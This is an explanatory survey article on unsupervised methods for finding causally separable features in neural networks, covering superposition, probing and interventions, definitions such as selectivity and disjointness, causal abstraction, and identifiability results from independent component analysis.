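# Unsupervised methods for finding causally separable features in neural networks

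## Features, superposition and interventions

An artificial neural network computes its output by arithmetic, using constants called weights that are set by training rather than by a programmer. Large networks have billions of weights, none of them labeled. Researchers use unsupervised methods for finding causally separable features to try to divide this arithmetic into parts they can study and change one at a time, without specifying in advance what to look for. In this literature, "feature" can mean either a property of the input that the network represents (for example, that the text is in French or that the subject of the sentence is plural) or the part of the network that represents that property. Loosely, a feature is causally separable when someone can describe and change its effect on the output without tracking the rest of the computation. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability,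 the field that tries to explain what networks do by examining how they compute it.

### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A network processes its input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list at a given layer for a given input is called the activation. It is a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per entry. To compute the next activation, the network multiplies the current one by a weight matrix, which makes each output number a weighted sum of all the input numbers. It then usually adds a constant, called the bias, to each sum and applies a simple nonlinear function. A common one is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The nonlinear function's outputs are called neurons.

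The transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude, arranges its layers in a particular way. It cuts a text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers with two parts each. The attention part, made up of several "heads" working in parallel, moves information between token positions. The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately: one weight matrix, a nonlinear function, a second weight matrix. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its result to it, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write as

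h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ and h′_ℓ is the vector just after the attention part has made its addition. This running sum is the residual stream. At the end, one more matrix converts it into a score for every possible next token.

The residual stream has few dimensions relative to the number of neurons that communicate through it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, put its width at hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the neurons below therefore outnumber the stream's dimensions by about 100 to 1.

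The stream also has no natural axes. If we rotated its coordinates and rotated every matrix that touches it to match, the outputs would be exactly the same, so there is no reason to expect the 317th number in the stream to mean anything on its own. But rotating the coordinates of the MLP neurons would change the outputs, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. The neurons therefore form what researchers call a privileged basis, and it makes little sense to ask what a single coordinate means outside such a basis.

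### Why single neurons are poor units

Some neurons have a clear meaning. Vision networks, for example, contain neurons that respond to curves and little else. Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the image classifier Inception v1, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A high value on a polysemantic neuron could reflect any of its meanings, and changing the value affects all of them together.

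The leading explanation is superposition: a network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with d. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built the smallest network that shows the effect. Its input x is a list of n made-up features, each of which is zero with some probability S (the sparsity) and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes x into a shorter vector h and then tries to rebuild it:

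h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training adjusts the matrix W and the bias b to reduce the error Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance given to feature i. Each column Wᵢ is the direction that represents feature i in the smaller space. Since the rebuilding step uses the transpose Wᵀ, the network recovers feature i from the dot product of h and Wᵢ.

The best way to arrange three equally important features in two dimensions is as an equilateral triangle, with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that a feature is either absent (0) or fully present (1), and that the bias is zero.

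| Features present | h | Wᵀh | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| All three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The network recovers a feature exactly when it occurs alone. The two values of −0.5 are interference, the false signal that each feature leaves in the others because their directions overlap, and ReLU removes them because they are negative. A purely linear network cannot remove them, so it never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions. When two features occur together, the ReLU network recovers each at half strength. When all three occur together, they cancel and it recovers none of them.

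Whether the triangle is a good choice depends on how rare the features are. If each is present 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the triangle has an expected squared error of about 0.004, compared with 0.05 for giving two features an axis each and dropping the third. If each is present half the time, the triangle's error is 0.56, slightly worse than the alternative's 0.50.

Elhage and colleagues observed this in the networks they trained. With five features of unequal importance, two dimensions and no sparsity, training kept the two most important features at right angles and discarded the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 per cent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The arrangements changed abruptly. Features that tended to occur together got perpendicular directions where there was room, and features that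 excluded each other got opposite ones. A follow-up with 1,000 features, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), adds that more frequent features are better represented. It also finds that weight decay, a routine training penalty on large weights, changes the degree of superposition, so how a network packs its features depends partly on incidental training choices.

The triangle also shows how polysemantic neurons could arise. If the two coordinates of h are treated as neurons, the first has the value 1 when the first feature is present and −0.5 when either the second or the third is. The second neuron has the value 0 for the first feature, 0.87 for the second and −0.87 for the third. Each neuron therefore responds to more than one feature, even though each feature has its own direction.

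Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what could be generalised from their toy networks, and Barez and colleagues, writing four years later, still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for superposition because they can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four mutually exclusive features, each with a different next token. If the neuron switches on for only one feature, the prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it switches on for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore pushes the neuron to respond to two features, even though there is no superposition.

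There is also evidence that researchers gave up on neurons too quickly. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for how Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 200 MLP neurons gave a nearly perfect account. This was as compact as an account using directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild activations from a few active units out of many. Earlier comparisons had mostly used the MLP's output, after the second weight matrix has mixed the neurons into the residual stream's arbitrary coordinates. Using the neurons themselves made the set about 100 times smaller. The result concerns groups of neurons chosen for a particular task, so it doesn't establish the single neuron as the right unit of analysis, and the residual stream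 has no neurons to use. But researchers do need to test whether learned directions outperform neurons in a fair comparison.

### Observing and intervening

The usual way to check whether a direction tracks a feature is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a labelled property from the activation. An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the activation, but not that anything later in the network depends on it.

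To find that out, one has to intervene by setting part of the computation to a chosen value and observing what changes downstream. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y, stores the result at some location, and then adds z. Given 1, 2 and 3, it outputs 6. We then run it on 4, 5 and 6, copy the vector at the suspected location, and paste it into the first run. If the location holds x + y and the rest of the network uses it, the output must change to 9 + 3 = 12. If the output stays at 6, the hypothesis is wrong, even if a probe can read x + y from that location. Geiger and colleagues also construct a network by hand in which a probe recovers the sum of two inputs without error, although the weights leading to the output make no use of it.

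Trained networks show the same gap between what probes can read and what the network uses. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), linear probes could read many task variables from the internal states of a network that solves Sudoku, mazes and abstract puzzles. Deleting the directions those probes relied on did about as little damage as deleting random directions, while replacing the whole state had a much larger effect. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer picked out the right answer 73.9 per cent of the time on trials where the model had just given the wrong one. That experiment involved no intervention, but its result is hard to reconcile with the view that a model uses all the information a probe can read. Elazar and colleagues (2021), as summarised in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*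 (2026), removed a property from a model's representations and measured the damage to its behaviour. They found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much the task depended on it.

Standard interventions include ablation and steering. Ablation removes part of the network, wholly or partially. Zero ablation sets the part's activation to zero, which is simple but may put the network in a state that never occurs in practice. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Ablating a direction means subtracting the activation's component along that direction. Steering raises or lowers a feature to change the output. Arora and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small sets of neurons that handled the step from city to state, and steering these neurons changed the answer.

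An intervention can have no effect even when the network uses the information it targets. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) describes a network that stores the same grammatical information twice but uses only one copy. An experimenter who edits only the unused copy will see no effect and may wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use that information.

In the triangle example, superposition also prevents us from changing one feature without changing the others, even if we know every direction exactly. Suppose only the second feature is present, so h is (−0.5, 0.87). Ablating the first feature's direction should have no effect, because that feature is absent, but it changes the vector to (0, 0.87) and reduces the second feature's readout from 1 to 0.75. Steering by adding the first feature to h at full strength interferes more, reducing the readout to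 0.5.

### Working without labels

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two approaches. Researchers can start from a human concept and search the network for a part that matches it, as a probe does, or they can break the network into parts first and then work out what each part does. "Unsupervised" describes the step of breaking up the network in the second approach. This step uses only the network and ordinary inputs, without labels, such as sentences marked true or false, or hand-written hypotheses like the one about x + y above.

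Researchers accept this handicap because networks often solve problems in ways nobody would have thought to write down. A small transformer trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) used Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. Image classifiers have identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A researcher with a list of concepts to test for would have included fins and scales, found some trace of both, and perhaps never checked for fingers. The argument is stronger for safety because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the most concerning failures may be ones that nobody has specified in advance.

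The parts that an unsupervised method finds are unlabeled, so somebody still has to describe what each one does and then test the description. When the concept of interest is already known, methods that use labels often do better. An unsupervised method also needs an assumption about what a good part looks like to take the place of labels, and a poor assumption gives poor parts. Principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the directions along which data vary most, can never return more directions than there are dimensions, so it would find at most two directions for the triangle's three features.

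Reverse engineering a network requires parts that people can study "in relative isolation" (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*). If an activation had 1,000 entries and each could only be high or low, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, far too many to examine, whereas describing each entry separately would be a large but feasible job. A trained network does not come divided into such parts, and the layers, attention heads and neurons its designers gave it do not reliably match them.

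## What it means for a feature to be causally separable

To study part of a network in isolation, a researcher must be able to ignore the rest for some purpose. That purpose might be to measure how often two features occur together, change one feature without side effects, predict what happens when two features change at once, delete everything the network doesn't use on a given input, or replace thousands of numbers with a short summary. Each purpose requires the network to meet a different condition, and a network can meet one while failing the others.

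### Statistical independence

Features are statistically independent when the values of some carry no information about the values of the rest. Total correlation measures how far a set of features z₁, …, zₙ departs from this:

TC(z₁, …, zₙ) = Σᵢ H(zᵢ) − H(z₁, …, zₙ)

Here H is entropy, the average uncertainty about a value, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Two fair coins flipped independently have a joint entropy of 2 bits, so their total correlation is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. If the second coin always copies the first, the joint entropy is 1 bit and the total correlation is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

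When features have zero total correlation, the frequency of any combination of their values is the product of the separate frequencies. This describes how the features vary across inputs, but not what the network does with them. Let a and b be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let the output be y = a + 2b + 3ab. Starting from a = b = 0, switching on a adds 1 and switching on b adds 2, but switching on both adds 6, which can't be predicted from the two separate effects.

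Dependent features can also have simple effects. Suppose a and b always take the same value in the data and y = a + 2b. Their total correlation is 1 bit, yet the effects of changing them add exactly. Observation can't show this, because y = 3a fits the same data equally well, but an experiment that sets a and b separately can distinguish the two formulas.

*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) characterises the hidden factors behind a dataset by how they act on the observed variables rather than by how their values are distributed. Two factors can therefore be correlated in the data and still count as independent. The paper is about the causes of data rather than the insides of a trained network, but the distinction also applies to features inside a network.

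### Selectivity and disjointness

Suppose that each candidate feature fᵢ has a concept zᵢ that it ought to control. The feature is selective if changing it leaves every other concept alone:

p(zⱼ | do(fᵢ = v)) = p(zⱼ) for every j ≠ i

The "do" marks an intervention that sets fᵢ to v. If the feature is selective, a researcher can edit one concept without side effects, at least on the other concepts that have been measured.

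In practice, selectivity comes in degrees. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measures selectivity by dividing the change in the target concept by the summed changes in all other concepts. A separate score, steering independence, measures whether other features also change the target concept. Both scores exclude competing values of the same concept, since making a text more positive necessarily makes it less negative.

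Disjointness concerns pairs of changes. Two features are disjoint if the effect of changing both equals the sum of their separate effects. With Δ for the change in some output,

Δ(fᵢ, fⱼ) = Δ(fᵢ) + Δ(fⱼ)

This lets a researcher predict the effects of pairs from experiments on single features. For 1,000 features, 1,000 experiments can replace 499,500. But single-feature experiments may not predict the effects of larger groups, even when they predict every pair. For example, if y = abc and all three features start at zero, setting any one or two of them to 1 leaves y at 0, so the predictions hold for every pair, but setting all three to 1 changes y to 1.

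A network can have disjoint features that aren't selective. Let y₁ = a + 0.5b and y₂ = b, where a is meant to control y₁ and b is meant to control y₂. The features are disjoint because their effects add up in both outputs, but b isn't selective because raising it by 1 to adjust y₂ also raises y₁ by 0.5. Mueller and colleagues found this combination in language models. The effect of steering two sparse-autoencoder latents together was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, but many of the latents also changed unrelated concepts.

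They interpret the additive effects as a sign that the latents act on non-overlapping subspaces, but additivity doesn't establish this. In any linear system, such as y = a + b, the effects of two features add even though both act on the same output.

The test comes from biology, where Xu, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Discovery of Pairwise Interactions from Unstructured Data*, looked for pairs of genes whose joint removal affects a cell in a way that neither removal alone would predict. Their version is much more demanding, because for every possible observation, the changes in probability from the two separate removals must sum to the change from the joint removal. When they do, changes in the average of any measurement also add. They reserve the word "separable" for a different condition, that two perturbations act on no hidden variable in common. Under their assumptions, the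 probability ratios of separable perturbations multiply instead of adding.

Whether effects add can depend on how we measure them, as Xu and colleagues illustrate with cells that live or die. Suppose one perturbation leaves 50 per cent of cells alive, another leaves 40 per cent, and the two act independently. Together they leave 20 per cent alive. The effects add if we measure the logarithm of the surviving fraction. They don't add if we measure the percentage of cells killed, because 50 per cent and 60 per cent sum to more than 100 per cent.

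The same thing happens with language models. Mueller and colleagues state the condition in probabilities but measure log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If a concept has a probability of 50 per cent and two features each add 2 to its log-odds, either feature alone raises the probability to 88 per cent and both together raise it to 98 per cent. The features are disjoint in log-odds but not in probability, where adding their separate effects would predict 126 per cent.

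### Removing parts in any combination

Ablation leads to another condition. Write a network's weights as a sum of components θ₁ + … + θ_C, and for each input x let S(x) be the components that we mark as used. Let m_c be the fraction of component c that we keep. Any-combination ablatability requires that

f(x | Σ m_c θ_c) ≈ f(x | Σ θ_c) whenever m_c = 1 for every c in S(x) and 0 ≤ m_c ≤ 1 for the rest

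In words, we can remove the unused components in any combination, fully or partially, and the output stays the same.

Parts count as unused only if we can remove any combination of them, fully or partially, without changing the output. Testing only their joint removal can miss parts that cancel each other. For example, let y = x + 5x − 5x and treat the three terms as parts. Removing the last two together leaves the output at x, but removing only the third gives 6x, removing only the second gives −4x, and removing half of the second gives −1.5x. Both terms therefore count as used. They are still disjoint, because the separate effects of removing them (−5x and +5x) add up to the joint effect of zero.

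This stricter condition lets a researcher combine explanations. If one set of components accounts for the output on one input and another set accounts for the output on a second, the two sets together must give approximately the right output on both. Without this condition, as Bushnaq and colleagues show, one could invent a component for every input that reproduces the network's output on that input by itself, and mark all the others as unused. Removing all the unused components would then preserve the output exactly, but the components would form a giant lookup table that doesn't explain how the network computes. The stricter condition excludes the table, because leaving some of the unused components in place would generally make the output wrong.

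The condition doesn't restrict how the used parts interact. It also holds trivially if we mark every part as used, so it's only useful together with a requirement to mark as few parts as possible.

Requiring the output to stay the same under every combination of ablations can also be too strict. Suppose an input leaves 1,000 parts unused, of which 500 each add 0.01 to the output and 500 each subtract 0.01. Removing all of them changes nothing, and removing each part with probability one half typically changes the output by about 0.16. But removing only the 500 that add changes it by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that someone searching for the worst combination can exploit this kind of noise, and that requiring full robustness could rule out decompositions they would want to keep. They don't have a settled threshold, and suggest judging a decomposition by the ablations people would realistically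 perform.

### Summaries that screen off the details

The last of the five definitions relates a summary to the details behind it. Let x be the details, s a summary computed from them, and y the quantity of interest. The summary screens off the details if

p(y | s, x) = p(y | s)

A summary s screens off the details x from an output y if, once s is known, x doesn't help predict y. This can hold however strongly the details interact. For example, let y = (a + b)² and s = a + b, where the features a and b are each 0 or 1. If s = 1, exactly one feature is on, and y is the same whichever it is. But the features aren't disjoint, because starting from zero, each one alone adds 1 to y and both together add 4.

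Temperature is the standard physical example. *Natural Latents* (2025) shows that in a gas at thermal equilibrium, given the temperature, the detailed state of one chunk carries no information about that of another, widely separated chunk. The paper calls this condition mediation and pairs it with redundancy. Here, redundancy means that the temperature is the same in every chunk and so doesn't depend on any particular one. For neural networks, *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes tools that would guarantee, or at least diagnose, when fine-grained fluctuations are safe to ignore.

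Some summaries satisfy the formula trivially, including the complete details and y itself. A useful summary has to be shorter than the details and contain more information than y. The formula also describes ordinary data, not interventions. If a and b are always equal in the data and y = b, then a screens off b because knowing a is enough to predict y, but setting b by hand would still change y. To draw a causal conclusion, a researcher therefore has to check that the summary still screens off the details under interventions on them.

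### Two kinds of nonlinear feature

Each letter in these examples stands for a feature that someone can read and set as a single number. Researchers call a feature nonlinear when this isn't possible, which can happen in two different ways.

Some features can be read only with a nonlinear function. For example, if two binary variables a and b each have their own axis, the feature "exactly one of a and b is on" is true at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and false at (0, 0) and (1, 1). Each pair lies at opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates the true points from the false ones. No weighted sum of the coordinates can therefore compute the feature, but the nonlinear function a + b − 2ab does. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives a less artificial example. Small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, developed nonlinear "onion"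 representations when researchers trained them to repeat strings of symbols.

Alternatively, the feature's values may fill a curved or multi-dimensional region, even though linear functions can read it easily. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a ring. Two weighted sums of the activation give a day's two coordinates, but neither coordinate is a feature in its own right. By the test in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), a feature is truly multi-dimensional if it is neither the sum of two statistically independent features nor the sum of two features that never occur together. Two independent on-off features, each with its own axis, produce the four corners of a square, and two mutually exclusive features produce points along the two axes. A ring fits neither pattern, because knowing one coordinate narrows the other to at most two values,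 and most points have two non-zero coordinates.

To change which day the activation represents, an intervention has to change both coordinates together. Changing only one usually moves the activation off the ring, to a point that doesn't represent any day.

Papers that use "linear" in different senses can appear to disagree about evidence. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites work on multi-dimensional features as evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* classes such features as linear, and reports that as of August 2025 no pretrained large language model was known to represent a causal variable nonlinearly.

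### Matching a network to a simpler causal model

Causal abstraction theory puts these questions in a common form. Researchers treat the network as a causal model with a variable for every neuron, and ask whether a smaller model, with variables that people understand, describes the same system. The earlier experiment on whether a network computes x + y before adding z was a test of this kind. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, write the condition as

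τ(Solve(M_I)) = Solve(M*_ω(I))

M is the network, M* is the smaller model, and I is an intervention on the network. "Solve" means running a model and recording the value of every variable. τ translates the network's states into states of the smaller model, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the smaller model. Intervening on the network and translating the resulting state must give the same answer as translating the intervention and carrying it out on the smaller model.

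Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task about two pairs of shapes. The correct answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. The smaller model computes whether the first pair matches, whether the second pair matches, and then whether those two results agree. Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a network by hand so that four neurons hold the first result and four others hold the second. The network outputs False for pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square, and also for square, pentagon, triangle, triangle. If we copy the second group of neurons from the second run into the first, both pairs count as matching and the output becomes True, which neither input produces by itself. Three shapes give 81 possible inputs, and Geiger and colleagues checked that the network and the smaller model agree on all of them and on every such copy from one or two other inputs.

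The theory also defines modular features by how interventions on them combine. Interventions that set different features must have the same effect in either order. If two interventions set the same feature, the later one must completely replace the earlier one. Neurons, perpendicular directions and attention heads all qualify.

In the earlier triangle example, the directions overlap, so the order in which we set their components changes the result. If we start from h = (0, 0) and set the component of h along the first direction to 1, then do the same along the second, we get (0.25, 1.30). In the opposite order, we get (1, 0.87). Superposition therefore violates the requirement that order not matter, even though this requirement is weaker than selectivity or disjointness. The features in y = a + 2b + 3ab, for example, satisfy it because setting a and b in either order gives the same result.

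Geiger and colleagues allow any reversible translation between neurons and features, including nonlinear ones, to include cases like the onion representations. Sutter and colleagues proved that this is too permissive. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, a network that solves a task matches *any* algorithm for that task if the translation is unrestricted. One assumption is that no two inputs produce the same activation, so the activation identifies the input. A flexible enough translation can then compute what the algorithm would do with that input and set the activation to produce the same output. In their experiments, nonlinear translations matched an algorithm perfectly to language models with random weights, even on examples not used to train the translation.

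A good match is therefore informative only if the translation is too simple to produce the match by itself. Researchers usually restrict the translation to rotations, which assumes that the features can be read out with linear functions. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how much complexity to allow.

Even with the translation fixed, the result depends on what the researcher tests. To measure an approximate match, Geiger and colleagues must choose which interventions to try and how often, how to compare the resulting states, and how to combine the comparisons into a score. In y = a + 2b + 3ab, switching on a adds 1 when b is off and 4 when b is on, so a test that never has both on together misses the interaction. If we raise each feature from zero by only 0.01, the joint effect is 0.0303, while adding the separate effects predicts 0.03, so a researcher who made only small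 changes could reasonably report that the two features are disjoint.

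## When hidden factors can be recovered without labels

Researchers use selectivity, disjointness and the other definitions to test features they have already picked out. An unsupervised method has to find the features first, and the data may not contain enough information to find them. Statisticians study this problem as independent component analysis (ICA). They assume that hidden factors s₁, …, s_d vary independently, that an unknown function f mixes them into the observations, x = f(s), and that only x is visible. The factors are identifiable if the data and the assumptions determine them uniquely, apart from harmless changes such as reordering them or rescaling each one.

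### Independence alone does not fix the factors

If f can be any smooth, invertible function, independence isn't enough to identify the factors. As *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) recounts, Darmois published a construction in 1952 that makes independent "factors" out of any data. For two observed variables, they are

y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁)

y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁)

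Here y₁ is the fraction of the data in which the first variable is no larger than x₁, and y₂ is the same kind of fraction for the second variable, calculated only over cases with the same value of the first. Within each such group, y₂ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it is independent of y₁, but we have learned nothing about how the data arose. Starting with the second variable gives a different independent pair, and so does first replacing x₁ with some function of both variables. Hyvärinen and Pajunen extended the construction to any number of variables in 1999, and *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) restates their proof.

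Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, start from the true factors and build rivals that mix them completely:

1. Replace each factor with its rank, the fraction of cases in which it is no larger. The ranks are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each rank into the matching value of a standard normal (bell-shaped) distribution.
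3. Rotate the resulting vector. Rotating independent standard normal variables gives independent standard normal variables again.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

Suppose a set of images shows discs whose brightness and size are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. If step 3 replaces the normal values z₁ and z₂ with (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2, a rotation combined with a reflection, the results are as follows.

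| Brightness, size | First mixed factor | Second mixed factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9, 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0.5, 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 0.9, 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

The mixed factors are independent and have the same distribution as brightness and size. A function that first undoes the mixing and then draws the disc produces the same images from them, so no number of images is enough to tell which pair is real. Both pairs have zero total correlation, but a method that returned the mixed pair would fail the selectivity test, because changing either mixed factor changes both the disc's brightness and its size.

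Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods meant to separate hidden factors. Some of these methods penalise total correlation directly. The random seed and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels.

The theorem applies to arbitrary datasets, but *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may have structure that steers a particular model towards the true factors. Recovering them then depends on an assumption about the data and the model, which researchers should state.

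### Assumptions that restore identifiability

Researchers have proposed several assumptions that exclude false solutions, and the disc example shows how each of them works.

One option is to restrict the decoder, the function f that turns factors into observations. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) gives the classical case, in which f is linear and the factors are identifiable as long as at most one of them has a normal distribution. Brightness and size fill a square when plotted against each other. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, whose coordinates depend on each other, because when one is extreme the other must be near the middle. Two normal factors with equal variance form a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation.

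Data from several environments can also help. *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) describes results that use an extra observed variable, such as an environment index, a time stamp or a class label. These results assume that the factors are independent given that variable. Suppose a second set of images contains only discs with a brightness above 0.5. Brightness and size are still independent there, but the two mixed factors are now dependent because they can no longer both be below 0.5. This works only if the factors' distributions differ enough between environments.

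Interventions have a similar effect. If an experimenter fixes the brightness at 0.5 and lets the size vary, the two mixed factors always add up to 1. Paired samples help when the samples in a pair differ in only a few factors. Two pictures of the same disc in different light differ in one true factor but in both mixed factors, so a method that selects for fewer changes will reject the mixture. A pair can also consist of two views of the same factors, such as a picture and a sound recording of one event. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* studies this setting.

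*On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) keeps the independence assumption and adds a sparsity assumption that each factor affects only some of the observed variables. Suppose a light meter responds only to brightness and a ruler only to size. If we describe the same readings using two mixtures of brightness and size, each reading depends on both mixtures, so the description using the true factors is sparser. Under such conditions, the factors are identifiable up to their order and an invertible change of scale for each. Sparse autoencoders rely on a different kind of sparsity, which limits how many features are active on any one input.

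Researchers who study trained networks choose the inputs, so they can create pairs and environments more easily than most scientists can. But to build a pair of sentences that differ only in tense, they must first identify tense as a factor, which is a form of labeling. For ordinary text, nobody knows how many factors there are or which of these assumptions holds. The theorems also concern the factors behind the data, which a network may represent in a mixed form or not at all.

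### Matching a network to almost any algorithm

Causal claims about trained networks run into the same difficulty. The proof by Sutter and colleagues that an unrestricted translation, or map, can match a network to any algorithm for its task rests on five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- At every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
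- The algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

They showed that the second condition almost surely holds for transformers with random initial weights, if the weights and activations are exact rather than rounded. The third condition can fail in theory when a network's final layers are too narrow for its vocabulary. The theorem covers only interventions that copy values from runs on other inputs, but researchers normally use this kind.

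They measured how often such an intervention produces the output that the algorithm predicts. In one task, a small network solved the earlier problem about two matching pairs, with vectors in place of shapes. With rotations as the map, agreement was high in the early layers and much lower in the third. The drop disappeared with a nonlinear map, so it may not show where the network keeps its intermediate results. The most complex map gave the predicted output more than 80 per cent of the time even for an untrained network.

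In a second task, language models had to name the person who receives something. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the answer is Juana. Models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, while models with 31 and 70 million did not. Nonlinear maps aligned the same algorithm with models of all four sizes, and with untrained models. So the map can supply the algorithm even when the network can't do the task, which goes beyond what the theorem proves.

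One reply is that such maps overfit. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme case of overfitting, since it relies on complete information about the activations and the network. They don't prove that anyone could learn it from limited data. In the mango task, a learned map worked on new sentences but failed when they used names absent from training. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* connects the problem to an old debate in philosophy about what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. There too, a loose enough mapping made it trivial to claim that a system carries out a computation, and many philosophers concluded that stricter criteria were needed. The paper recommends approaching the question through generalisation and prediction, and by that standard the failure on new names counts against the learned map.

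Another reply is to require each variable of the algorithm to have its own block of the network's variables, a condition *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) states formally. This helps show where a variable is represented, but it doesn't solve the problem if an unrestricted map is applied first, because the map can move the necessary information into any block.

Some evidence also supports the usual reply, which is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, the match under linear maps improved during training at roughly the same pace as the model's own performance, while the match under the most complex map was nearly perfect from the start. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

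*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can produce entirely spurious matches. Suppose that the first coordinate of an activation records the subject's gender, with −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and that no later part of the network uses it. The second coordinate controls the verb, which is plural when the value is positive. "The man" gives (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" gives (1, −0.5), so both get a singular verb. If we treat the direction (1, 1) as a candidate feature and copy its value from the woman's sentence into the man's, the man's activation becomes (0, 0.5) and the verb becomes plural. The experiment seems to show that the network uses gender to choose between "is" and "are", although gender has no effect on that choice.

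The researchers found an implausible feature of this kind in the language model Pythia 1B, and another in Llama 3.1 8B that looks plausible. When people add two-digit numbers, they carry a one if the last digits sum to more than 9. Copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should therefore change the answer from 91 to 81. The researchers could not find a feature that did this using rotations, but they found one in two dimensions of the activation using a slightly more flexible linear map. Yet ablating those two dimensions reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while ablating random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1. This suggests that the model hardly needs the supposed carry feature to add, a problem the copying experiment had not revealed. The ablation isn't conclusive, however, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

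### Factored representations in transformers

Networks may still separate hidden factors by themselves when the data are suited to it. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial data with known factors.

Their data come from variants of the hidden Markov model, a process with a hidden state that emits a token at each step and moves at random to a new state. An observer who sees only the tokens can assign a probability to each state and update these probabilities after every token. This list of probabilities is called a belief state, and the arrangement of all the belief states that can occur is the belief-state geometry. The same group had earlier found such geometries in the residual streams of transformers.

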